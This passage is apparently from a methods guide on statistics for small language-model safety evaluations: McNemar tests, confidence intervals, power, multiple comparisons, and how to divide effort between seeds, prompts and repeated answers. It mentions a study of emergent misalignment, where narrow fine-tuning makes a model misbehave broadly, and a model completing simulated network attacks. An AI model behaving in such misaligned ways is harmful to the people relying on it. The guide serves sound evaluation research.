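The invented team's two models have overlapping Wilson intervals, 18% to 45% for the original and 7% to 29% for the fine-tuned one. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) lists reading overlapping error bars by eye as a common practice that doesn't show whether two models differ. Many readers would take the overlap here to mean these two don't really differ.

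The overlap rule is too strict. The two 95% intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors, which here is 1.96 × (7.2 + 5.6), or about 25 points. But two independent scores are rarely both far off in opposite directions, so the standard error of their difference is smaller than that sum. Here it is the square root of 7.2² + 5.6², or 9.1 points, so a gap of about 18 points (1.96 × 9.1) would be enough.

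Even 18 points is more than the team needs, because the calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts.

### What pairing removes

If the team's 40 prompts happen to include many requests that models rarely refuse, both models will score worse, and the difference between them will barely move. A paired comparison, which compares the models prompt by prompt, takes advantage of this. Wang calls the extra power "free" and recommends paired analysis generally. The variance of the difference is

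$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

where the last term is large when the models tend to fail on the same items. If they tended to fail on different ones, the term would be negative and pairing would widen the interval, but that is unusual for two models of the same kind.

To use the formula, the team needs both verdicts on each prompt. Suppose they were as follows.

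| | Fine-tuned model complied | Fine-tuned model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model complied | 4 | 8 |
| Original model refused | 2 | 26 |

So 8 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 2 changed the other way. With *b* and *c* for these two counts, *n* prompts and a difference of *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, the paired standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 - 0.0225}{40}} \approx 0.075$$

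or 7.5 points instead of 9.2. An unpaired study would need about 59 prompts per model to be as precise. Anyone who has only the published totals, 12 and 6, can't do this calculation, which is a good reason to publish the verdict on every item.

### The exact McNemar test

The 4 prompts that both models fulfilled and the 26 that both refused don't favour either model. McNemar's test uses only the 10 that changed. If the two models had the same compliance rate, a changed prompt would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption:

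$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{2}}{2^{10}} = 2 \times \frac{1+10+45}{1024} \approx 0.109$$

In SciPy, `binomtest(2, 10).pvalue` gives the same number. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one isn't, although the compliance rate halved. A net change of 6 prompts would be significant only if no prompt had changed the other way (6 against 0 gives p = 0.031, while 7 against 1 gives p = 0.070).

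The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the false positive rates of several versions of the test at the 5% level, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With 35 to 60 pairs, the exact test's rate averaged 2.1% and never exceeded 3.1%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Its rate never exceeded 5% in any scenario, and it needed fewer pairs than the exact test to detect the same effect. For the invented study, the mid-p value is 0.109 − 0.044 = 0.065.

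Fagerland and colleagues would drop the exact test. Mid-p looks like the better default, but a team should choose its test before it sees the data. For these 40 prompts, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.109, mid-p gives 0.065, the standard large-sample version gives 0.058, and dividing the difference by its paired standard error gives 0.047. Only the last is below 0.05, so someone who tried all four could get a significant result by reporting that one.

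One grading mistake could have the same effect. If a person decides that the answer to one of the two prompts that changed for the worse was really a refusal, the split becomes 8 against 1 and the exact p-value falls to 0.039. Arawjo warns against running any test directly on a language model's grades. In one of his demonstrations, a grader in "substantial agreement" with people would have led a researcher to publish a false finding. With only 80 answers, the team can avoid this by grading them by hand before calculating anything.

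### An interval for the difference

A p-value of 0.109 doesn't tell the team how large the improvement might be. An interval for the difference does.

| Method | 95% interval for the fall in compliance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Usual, ignoring the pairing | −3.0 to 33.0 |
| Usual, paired | 0.2 to 29.8 |
| Bonett-Price | −1.3 to 29.9 |
| Tango's score interval | −0.6 to 31.1 |
| Bayesian, paired | about −1 to 29 |

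A negative fall means the score rose. The usual paired interval just excludes zero, but like the usual interval for a single score, it tends to be too narrow in small samples. The Bonett-Price interval is the easiest improvement to calculate by hand. As *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) explains, it adds one to each of the two counts of changed prompts and then applies the usual formula. Here that means using 9 and 3 instead of 8 and 2, with 42 prompts instead of 40. Tango's interval works like Wilson's, by including every difference that the data don't contradict. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a review of medical test comparisons, cites simulations in which Tango's interval was among the best.

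The Bayesian interval in the table starts from a uniform prior over the four possible outcomes for a prompt. In Python, `numpy.random.dirichlet([5, 9, 3, 27], 20000)` draws plausible values for the four shares (each number in the list is a count from the table plus one). Subtracting the third column from the second gives plausible values for the fall, and the interval is the middle 95% of these. About 97% of them are above zero, so under this prior the fine-tuned model is probably safer.

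Bowyer and colleagues recommend a slightly more complex Bayesian model that estimates the correlation between the two models' results. In their simulations of paired comparisons, the usual interval and the bootstrap both contained the true difference too rarely when there were few items. Arawjo reports that the small-sample Bayesian method for paired yes-or-no results works less well above about 125 items.

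### Reading an inconclusive result

All the better intervals run from about −1 to about 30 points. The data are compatible with a fine-tune that does nothing and with one that removes nearly all of the original model's 30% compliance. "Fine-tuning had no significant effect" is accurate, but readers may take it to mean "no effect", which the study doesn't support. It's more useful to write that compliance fell by 15 points, with a 95% interval from a 1-point rise to a 31-point fall, and that 40 prompts are too few to determine whether fine-tuning reduces compliance.

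To claim that two models are about equally safe, a team must first decide how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and then show that the confidence interval for the difference, normally a 90% interval, lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Failing to find a difference is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that fixes these equivalence bounds in advance. Even if two models are equally safe and disagree on only 10% of prompts, a team would need about 340 shared prompts for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other.

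The same work includes a null test, which compares two samples from one model, so there is no true difference to find. The invented team could easily do the same by running the 40 prompts through its original model a second time. If many verdicts change between those two passes, answer sampling alone produces many of the changes the team would otherwise attribute to fine-tuning.

### Three successes in ten, and six in ten

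Small comparisons also appear in prominent evaluations. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of the 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as "stronger" and adds that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates of what frontier models can do.

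These attempts have no natural pairs, because attempt 4 by one checkpoint has no particular connection to attempt 4 by the other. Fisher's exact test is the usual choice for unpaired counts this small. Given 9 successes in 20 attempts, it gives a 37% probability that chance would divide them between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. Newcombe's interval for the difference, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates, runs from 12 points worse to 60 points better.

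Fisher's test is conservative, as Bowyer and colleagues note, but a less strict test wouldn't fix this comparison. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test on ten attempts per checkpoint would detect that large difference only about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 48 attempts per checkpoint. So the non-significant result is hardly evidence against an improvement either.

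AISI's claim also has support from outside this comparison. The newer checkpoint finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, so that finding needs no significance test. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at the second simulation and failed every one, an exact test that combines the two simulations gives p of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint is probably better at these two simulations, but ten attempts are too few to show precisely how much better. AISI's larger claim, that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling within months, comes from a separate set of tasks and doesn't depend on this comparison.

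### How many items a comparison needs

The chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect is real, is its power. Researchers often aim for 80%. When two models answer different prompts, the approximate number of prompts for each model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true compliance rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 30% to 15%, *n* is 121, so the team would need 242 different prompts in all.

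With shared prompts, the number depends on *ψ*, the share of prompts on which the models' verdicts differ, and *δ*, the difference in compliance rates:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

If 20% of prompts change from compliance to refusal and 5% change the other way, *ψ* is 0.25, *δ* is 0.15 and *n* is about 85. Another published formula, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses for medical tests, gives about 80, so these figures are approximate. A team planning to use the exact McNemar test should add about 10% to *n*.

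*ψ*, the share of items on which the two models' verdicts differ, is hard to guess beforehand. For a fall from 30% to 15%, its minimum is 15%, which occurs when every change is in the same direction. If the two models' verdicts were unrelated, *ψ* would be 36% and pairing would gain nothing.

| Share of prompts that change | Shared prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 15% | 50 |
| 20% | 68 |
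| 25% | 85 |
| 30% | 103 |
| 36% | 124 |

A pilot study on separate prompts can supply a rough value. Without one, the team should plan for the pessimistic end of the table.

Halving the effect to 7.5 points, with the two models' results still differing on 25% of prompts, increases the number of prompts needed from 85 to about 350. Safer models are also harder to compare, because there are fewer failures to count. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140 prompts per model if each model answers a different set.

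Simulation can estimate a test's power when no formula fits. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes how to assume an effect, generate thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size, run the intended test on each, and count how often the result is significant and in the right direction. In the paper's example, 65% of people truly prefer one of two dialogue systems. A sample of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30%.

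They also estimated that, for the three smallest test sets they examined from GLUE, a benchmark collection widely used at the time, the typical published improvement was too small for the test set to detect reliably. One of these, a sentence-comparison task called MRPC, has 1,725 test items, more than forty times as many as the invented team has. The smallest improvement it could reliably detect was 1.62 points, while papers that claimed a new record had gained 0.63 points on average. Overall, they predicted that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. These estimates come from regressions, since most of the papers had not reported a significance test, and researchers have since moved on to other benchmarks.

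### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A study with low power will usually miss a real effect. When it finds one, it tends to overstate the effect's size, because only an overestimate is large enough to be statistically significant.

Suppose many teams repeat the 40-prompt study with fresh prompts, and in truth 20% of prompts change for the better and 5% for the worse, a fall of 15 points. About 36% of the teams would get a significant result from the exact McNemar test, and those teams would report an average fall of 22 or 23 points, one and a half times the true one. If only they published, the published studies would agree on a fall that is far too large, even though each team had done its study correctly and reported its results in full.

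The distortion grows as the true effect shrinks. If 10% of prompts change for the better and 5% for the worse, the true fall is 5 points. Only about 5% of teams would get a significant result, and those results would show an average fall of about 18 points. Roughly one in a hundred significant results would wrongly suggest that the fine-tuning had made the model more harmful. Card and colleagues use Gelman and Carlin's terms for these problems, Type-M (magnitude) and Type-S (sign) errors. With 85 prompts and a true fall of 15 points, the average exaggeration is only about 12%.

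A surprisingly large, statistically significant effect deserves more suspicion when it comes from a small study than from a large one. Researchers who build on it should plan the follow-up for a smaller effect than the published one, or the follow-up will also have too little statistical power.

Power calculations belong before the study. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect to explain a disappointing result. That calculation gives no information beyond the p-value, and the interval for the difference already shows which effects remain possible.

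### Several comparisons at once

A 5% threshold gives, on average, one false alarm in twenty comparisons where nothing differs. With five independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Comparing nine models with each other takes 36 comparisons. If each test had a true 5% error rate, a benchmark that covers 44 kinds of risk would produce about two false alarms for two equally safe models.

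The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's correction gives the same protection against even one false alarm and never detects fewer real differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by the number of comparisons, the second by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it, and none may exceed 1.

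Say the team tried five fine-tuning recipes and compared each resulting model with the original on the same 40 prompts.

| Recipe | Changed to refusal | Changed to compliance | Exact p | Multiply by | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.012 | 4 | 0.047 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 3 | 0.117 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 2 | 0.219 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |

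Recipe C looked significant on its own but doesn't after correction. Recipe B is still significant, though Bonferroni would have raised its p-value to 0.059. The table also doesn't show that A is better than C, since the team compared each only with the original.

Which comparisons to correct together is a matter of judgement. *CARE* (2026), a study of a model for online counselling, applied Holm's correction to three comparisons within each measure, and analysed Hebrew and Arabic separately. This limits false alarms for each measure in each language, but not across the whole paper. The choice made little difference there because the p-values for its main language measure were close to zero, but it could determine the conclusion of a study with borderline results. A team should name one main comparison beforehand, correct the others as a group, and state how many comparisons it made, including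 any left out of the paper.

Researchers who compare many models sometimes use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) combined it with McNemar tests between pairs of language models, and most pairs still differed significantly. *evalci* reanalysed a published comparison of nine models on MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction. For larger designs, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores, with a term for each question. With two language models, this gives the same answer as the paired method.

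Splitting a small test set by category can make a significant result impossible, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. With five prompts in a category, the exact McNemar test cannot reach p = 0.05, because the p-value is 0.0625 even when all five change the same way.

### Two trained models, not two training methods

If the team writes 60 more prompts and gets a clearly significant result, it will have shown that the model it trained with seed 42 complies less often than the original on requests of this kind. This wouldn't establish that the training method generally has that effect, because the team tested only one set of fine-tuned weights.

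The widest gap that Fraser and colleagues found between two training seeds was 73% against 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Even a test that ignores the pairing gives p of about 0.001, though that figure is not corrected for selecting the widest gap. A researcher who had used a different recipe for each run would have wrongly attributed the gap to the recipe.

A team comparing methods has to train several models with each, and can then pair the results in more than one way. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of selecting varied answers from generated pools, tests its results both by question and by pool. Pairing by question shows whether a difference would hold for other questions, while pairing by pool keeps the questions fixed and shows whether it would hold for other pools. In one set of comparisons, the test by pool found a difference for both versions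 of the new method, but the test by question found none.

If a team fine-tunes a model with five different training seeds and all five versions comply less often than the original, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625. Six out of six gives 0.031. This is evidence about other seeds, but only on the 40 prompts the team used. For evidence about other prompts, the team can average each prompt's verdicts over the fine-tuned models and compare that average with the original model's verdict on the same prompt. A claim that the method makes models safer on harmful requests in general needs both kinds of evidence.

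## Dividing effort between test items, seeds and repeated answers

The invented team could improve its study by training with more seeds, writing more prompts or sampling several answers to each prompt. Each option takes time or compute and reduces a different part of the uncertainty, so the team should first work out which part is largest.

### One formula for the whole design

Suppose the team fine-tunes with *S* training seeds, gives every resulting model the same *n* prompts, and samples *K* answers to each prompt. The variance of the average compliance rate is

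$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed×item}}}{Sn} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{SnK}$$

and the standard error is its square root. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a longer formula of the same kind, with extra terms for the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the grader.

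| Part of the variance | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Some seeds produce models that comply more often overall | More seeds |
| Item | Models comply with some requests more readily than others, whatever the seed | More prompts |
| Seed-by-item | One seed's model has weak spots that another's doesn't | More seeds or more prompts |
| Answer | The same model answers the same prompt differently on different attempts | More seeds, more prompts or more answers per prompt |

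For a compliance rate of 15%, the variance of a single verdict is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. Assume that 0.08 of this is item variance. The remaining 0.0475 is seed-by-item and answer variance, which a study with one answer per prompt can't separate. Assume too that the models' true compliance rates have a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, which is a variance of 0.0009. With one seed and 40 prompts,

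$$SE = \sqrt{0.0009 + \frac{0.08}{40} + \frac{0.0475}{40}} \approx 0.064$$

or 6.4 points. This is more than the 5.6 points from the ordinary formula because it also allows for a different training seed. To include repeated answers, the next table splits the 0.0475 into 0.0075 for seed-by-item variance and 0.04 for answer variance.

| Seeds | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Answers to grade | Standard error, in points |
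|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 40 | 1 | 200 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 80 | 1 | 400 | 3.6 |

With 40 prompts, the standard error never falls below 4.5 points however many seeds the team runs, because the item term stays at 0.08/40. Running only one seed keeps it at 3.0 points or more, even with unlimited prompts. Repeated answers help least here, since unlimited answers from one model to the same 40 prompts would still leave a standard error of 5.6 points.

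Doubling the prompts works about as well as training four more models and usually takes far fewer resources. But calculating the 5.0 points for one seed and 80 prompts requires knowing that seeds differ by about 3 points. A team that trained only once would calculate 4.0 points from its own data and couldn't tell how much to add for differences between seeds.

These results also depend on how much of the 0.1275 is item variance. If item variance were only 0.04, five seeds with 40 prompts would give 4.0 points instead of 4.9, and adding seeds could not reduce it below 3.2.

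### When the item term can go

If the claim concerns only these 40 prompts, the item term disappears, and the standard error with five seeds falls from 4.9 to 2.0 points.

In an intermediate case, a team draws prompts at random from a fixed benchmark and makes a claim about that benchmark. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the item term by 1 − *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of prompts drawn and *N* is the size of the benchmark. Drawing 40 of HarmBench's 400 prompts reduces the item term by only a tenth, while using the whole benchmark reduces it to zero.

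Safety papers rarely make claims this narrow, because readers want to know about requests users haven't written yet. A team that drops the item term should therefore write "on these 40 prompts" wherever it states the result, including in the abstract.

### What repeated answers can buy

For a single trained model, Wang divides the variance of one graded answer into two parts with the law of total variance:

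$$\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[E_\epsilon[A]\big] + E_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Here *A* is the grade, *x* is the question and *ε* is the set of random choices behind the answer. Data noise is the variance of the questions' average grades. Prediction noise is the variance among answers to the same question, averaged over the questions. A model that always complies with half the prompts and never with the rest has only data noise, while one that complies with every prompt half the time has only prediction noise. Both would score about 50%, but repeated answers would reduce the noise in the score only for the second.

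Real tests also differ in this way. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems on which language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but their results varied more from question to question. The reverse was true on problems about whether an argument is valid, so repeating questions would help more there.

Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In one example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. "Averaging" here means sampling enough answers per problem to remove most of the prediction noise.

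| Comparison | Standard error of the difference, in points | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, with averaging | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing and averaging work especially well together because most of the noise left after pairing comes from chance in the answers, which averaging reduces. Wang found that this prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. In one comparison of two versions of a coding model, the prediction part of the standard error was about six times the data part. With one answer per problem, the versions differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five successive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

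This is consistent with the advice to write more prompts, because new prompts reduce both kinds of noise, while repeated answers reduce only one. If adding a new prompt took no more effort than getting another answer to an old one, the new prompt would always be at least as good a choice. Averaging repeated answers is valuable on HumanEval because it has 164 problems and nobody can easily add more.

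The invented comparison had a paired standard error of 7.5 points. Suppose the variance of 0.2275 per prompt includes 0.10 from answer sampling. Five answers per prompt from each model would reduce the standard error to 6.1 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it to 5.6. Using 80 prompts with one answer from each model would reduce it to 5.3.

Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so prediction noise may matter less for refusals. Temperature also affects which kind of noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8.

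Repeating runs at a low temperature adds little precision to a single score. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each of two prompt templates five times, mostly at temperature 0.3. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by at most 14%, and by at most 23% for the model that varied most.

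Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and model B has 61%. With enough answers per question, the test will show that B is better on average, although few people would care about one percentage point.

### How often refusals change

Larsen ran the 876 harmful prompts on four open models in 20 settings (four temperatures with five answer-sampling seeds each). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one of the three labels (refuse, partial or comply). When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so labels should change less often in a study with a yes-or-no grader.

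The top row of this table gives the range across the four models. The other rows are for Llama 3.1 8B and show how often the majority label from one or three answers matched the majority label from five.

| | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose label changed across five seeds | 5% to 12% | 10% to 18% | 11% to 20% | 13% to 24% |
| One answer matches the majority of five | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
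| Three answers match the majority of five | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The October 2026 version of the paper recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a study pools several temperatures. Its conclusion still mentions a minimum of three regardless of temperature, but the table doesn't support that number for 97% agreement at temperature 0.7.

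Some of these changes come from the grader. At temperature 0, the labels for Qwen 2.5 7B changed on 81 prompts. On at least 9 of those, the model gave the same answer all five times, so only the grader had varied. For the two models that both of Larsen's graders labelled, keeping only the answers on which the graders agreed lowered the share of prompts with changing labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop isn't a reliable measure of grader noise, because the graders may disagree most on borderline answers.

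The agreement figures are also too high. Larsen's reference label is the majority of five answers, and the smaller samples are drawn from those same five, so using all five automatically gives 100% agreement. Five new answers might produce a different majority, especially on prompts that the model fulfils about half the time.

Larsen's advice is most useful to someone who needs a dependable label for each prompt, for instance to find the requests on which a model wavers. Such labels aren't necessary for estimating an average compliance rate. If a model fulfils a request 30% of the time, a majority vote will usually record a refusal, and a score based on such votes will be too low. The average of single answers is noisier but doesn't have this bias. A team that samples three answers per prompt should therefore average the three verdicts instead of taking a majority vote.

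Repeated answers are also useful for studying the risk from a user who may keep asking. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of model and prompt in which at least one of the 20 answers complied. At the observed rates, half of these combinations would take about two attempts or fewer, on average, to produce a compliant answer.

Repeating answers does little to reduce the error that comes from the choice of grader. Messing had three language models grade 141 answers to safety prompts. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 17%. Variation between repeated calls with identical settings accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompt wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the basic design. A much larger design with eight repetitions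 cost 120 times as much as the basic one and improved on this by only another 5%. Averaging several graders' ratings won't remove a mistake they all make.

### Eight questions, eight hundred answers

Repeated answers mislead most when researchers count them as new test items, an error called pseudo-replication. Suppose another team studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The team samples 100 answers to each of 8 questions. The shares of misaligned answers are 60%, 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 0% and 0%, which average 20%.

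If the team treats these as 800 independent answers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{800}} \approx 0.014$$

and the interval runs from 17% to 23%. But a ninth question could plausibly have a rate of 0% or 60%. To allow for that, the team should treat each question's rate as one observation. The eight rates have a standard deviation of 21.5 points, so the standard error of their average is 21.5/√8, or 7.6 points. A 95% interval based on the *t* distribution, which suits small samples, runs from 2% to 38%. It is only a rough guide with eight such uneven rates, but it is far more honest than the narrow one.

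Sampling 1,000 answers to each question would reduce the apparent standard error to 0.4 points but barely change the real one. A team also cannot assume that its questions behave alike. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment that narrow fine-tuning produces as broad but uneven across evaluation questions.

For a claim about these eight questions alone, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the pooled calculation slightly overstates it. Zhou and colleagues found larger discrepancies when they pooled five runs of 99 problems into 495 results. Their intervals were typically about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems and twice as wide as necessary for claims about the same 99. After they corrected the intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close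 to separate.

### Resampling seeds and prompts together

Once a team has several seeds, its results form a table with one row per seed and one column per prompt. Verdicts in the same row share a model, and verdicts in the same column share a prompt, so an interval has to allow for both. A two-way bootstrap does this by resampling rows and columns separately. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a version for language models. For five seeds and 40 prompts, it works as follows:

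1. Fill each cell with the model's verdict on that prompt, or with the average verdict if there are several answers.
2. Draw five seeds at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw 40 prompts in the same way, and use this one set of prompts for all the drawn seeds.
4. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. In NumPy, with the draws in `s` and `i`, this is `table[np.ix_(s, i)].mean()`.
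5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare the fine-tuned models with the original, the team subtracts the original model's average on the same drawn prompts in step 4. The original is a single model, so it has no seeds to resample. If two fine-tuning methods each have several seeds, the team draws seeds separately for each method, unless each pair of models started from a shared checkpoint.

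Resampling only the seeds or only the test items can lead to a different conclusion from resampling both. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 models with each of two methods for reducing gender bias and tested them on 60 occupations. When they resampled only the seeds, the difference between the methods had a p-value of 0.005. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132.

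Resampling the 200 verdicts individually would be even worse. Under the variances assumed for the invented study, it would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, half the true 4.9. The two-way bootstrap would give about 5.2 on average. It tends to overestimate slightly because it counts the variance specific to single cells about three times, as Owen (2007) explains in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*. Owen also cites McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap is exact for data of this shape. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two dimensions, so a team could resample graders as well.

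Owen's result and the theory behind Sellam and colleagues' method both assume many rows and many columns. On average, the bootstrap captures only four fifths of the seed variance with five seeds, half with two, and none with one. It also can't produce a model unlike those in the table.

A hierarchical model is the main alternative. It assigns each seed and each prompt its own effect on the log-odds of compliance:

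$$\log\frac{p_{si}}{1-p_{si}} = \mu + a_s + b_i$$

where *p* is the chance that the model from seed *s* complies with prompt *i*. The seed effects *a* and the prompt effects *b* each come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the model estimates how wide those distributions are. In practice:

1. Arrange the data with one row per answer and columns for the seed, the prompt and the verdict.
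2. Fit the model. In the R package lme4, the command is `glmer(complied ~ 1 + (1|seed) + (1|prompt), family = binomial)`. With several answers per prompt, add `(1|seed:prompt)` for the weak spots of particular models.
3. Simulate many new seeds and prompts from the fitted distributions and average their compliance probabilities. Converting *μ* directly into a probability gives the rate for a typical prompt, which is usually lower than the average rate when most prompts produce refusals.
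4. For an interval, fit the same model with Bayesian software and repeat step 3 for each set of plausible values that it returns.

Keller and colleagues found that well-specified models of this kind give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions. A normal distribution describes prompt effects poorly when the model under test always refuses most requests and always fulfils a few.

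With only three seeds, the software often estimates the seed variance as exactly zero, so the interval leaves out variation between seeds. A Bayesian prior prevents this, but with so few seeds the prior largely determines how much seed variance the interval includes. The team should try two reasonable priors and report both intervals if they differ much.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose one graded answer takes one unit of effort, writing and checking a new prompt takes 20, and a fine-tuning run takes 500. A team with 5,000 units can divide them as follows.

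1. **Decide what the claim covers.** If it concerns a training method, plan for several seeds. If it concerns harmful requests in general, keep the item term.

2. **Run a small pilot.** Sample two answers to each of about 40 prompts that won't be in the final test. Half the share of prompts on which the two verdicts differ estimates the answer variance, so 3 changes in 40 give about 0.04. Subtracting this from *p*(1 − *p*) leaves roughly the item and seed-by-item variance. Wang warns against estimating answer variance from the spread of total scores between runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers each, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times as large as when he worked question by question.

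3. **Assume a range for the seed variance.** The question-by-question shortcut doesn't work for training seeds, because one seed affects a model's answers to every prompt. Unless earlier runs are available, try a standard deviation of 3 points and a pessimistic 6.

4. **Decide whether to repeat answers.** For one trained model, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives the best number per prompt:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a prompt}}{\text{cost of an answer}}}$$

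For a single seed, the item variance here includes the seed-by-item part, so the formula gives √(0.04/0.0875 × 20), or about 3 answers per prompt. With the effort needed for 40 prompts with one answer each, the team could instead use 36 prompts with three answers each, but this lowers the standard error only from 6.4 to 6.1 points. With several seeds, each prompt already receives several answers, so one per model is usually enough.

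5. **Compare the designs that the budget allows.** Each row below costs just under or exactly 5,000 units, with one answer per prompt from each model.

| Seeds | Prompts | Standard error if seeds differ by 3 points | Standard error if seeds differ by 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 181 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 152 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 35 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

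6. **Choose a design that does well under both assumptions.** Five seeds and 100 prompts are nearly the best choice if seeds differ by 3 points and the best in the table if they differ by 6. Five seeds also give a better estimate of the seed variance than three. Sampling a second answer to every prompt would leave money for only 83 prompts and raise the standard error from 3.3 to 3.5 points.

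## Writing up a small evaluation

Suppose the invented team can't afford more seeds or prompts and publishes the study it has already run. Its first draft of the abstract reads:

> Our fine-tuning halves harmful compliance, from 30.0% to 15.0%. The result is fully reproducible (seed 42, pinned libraries).

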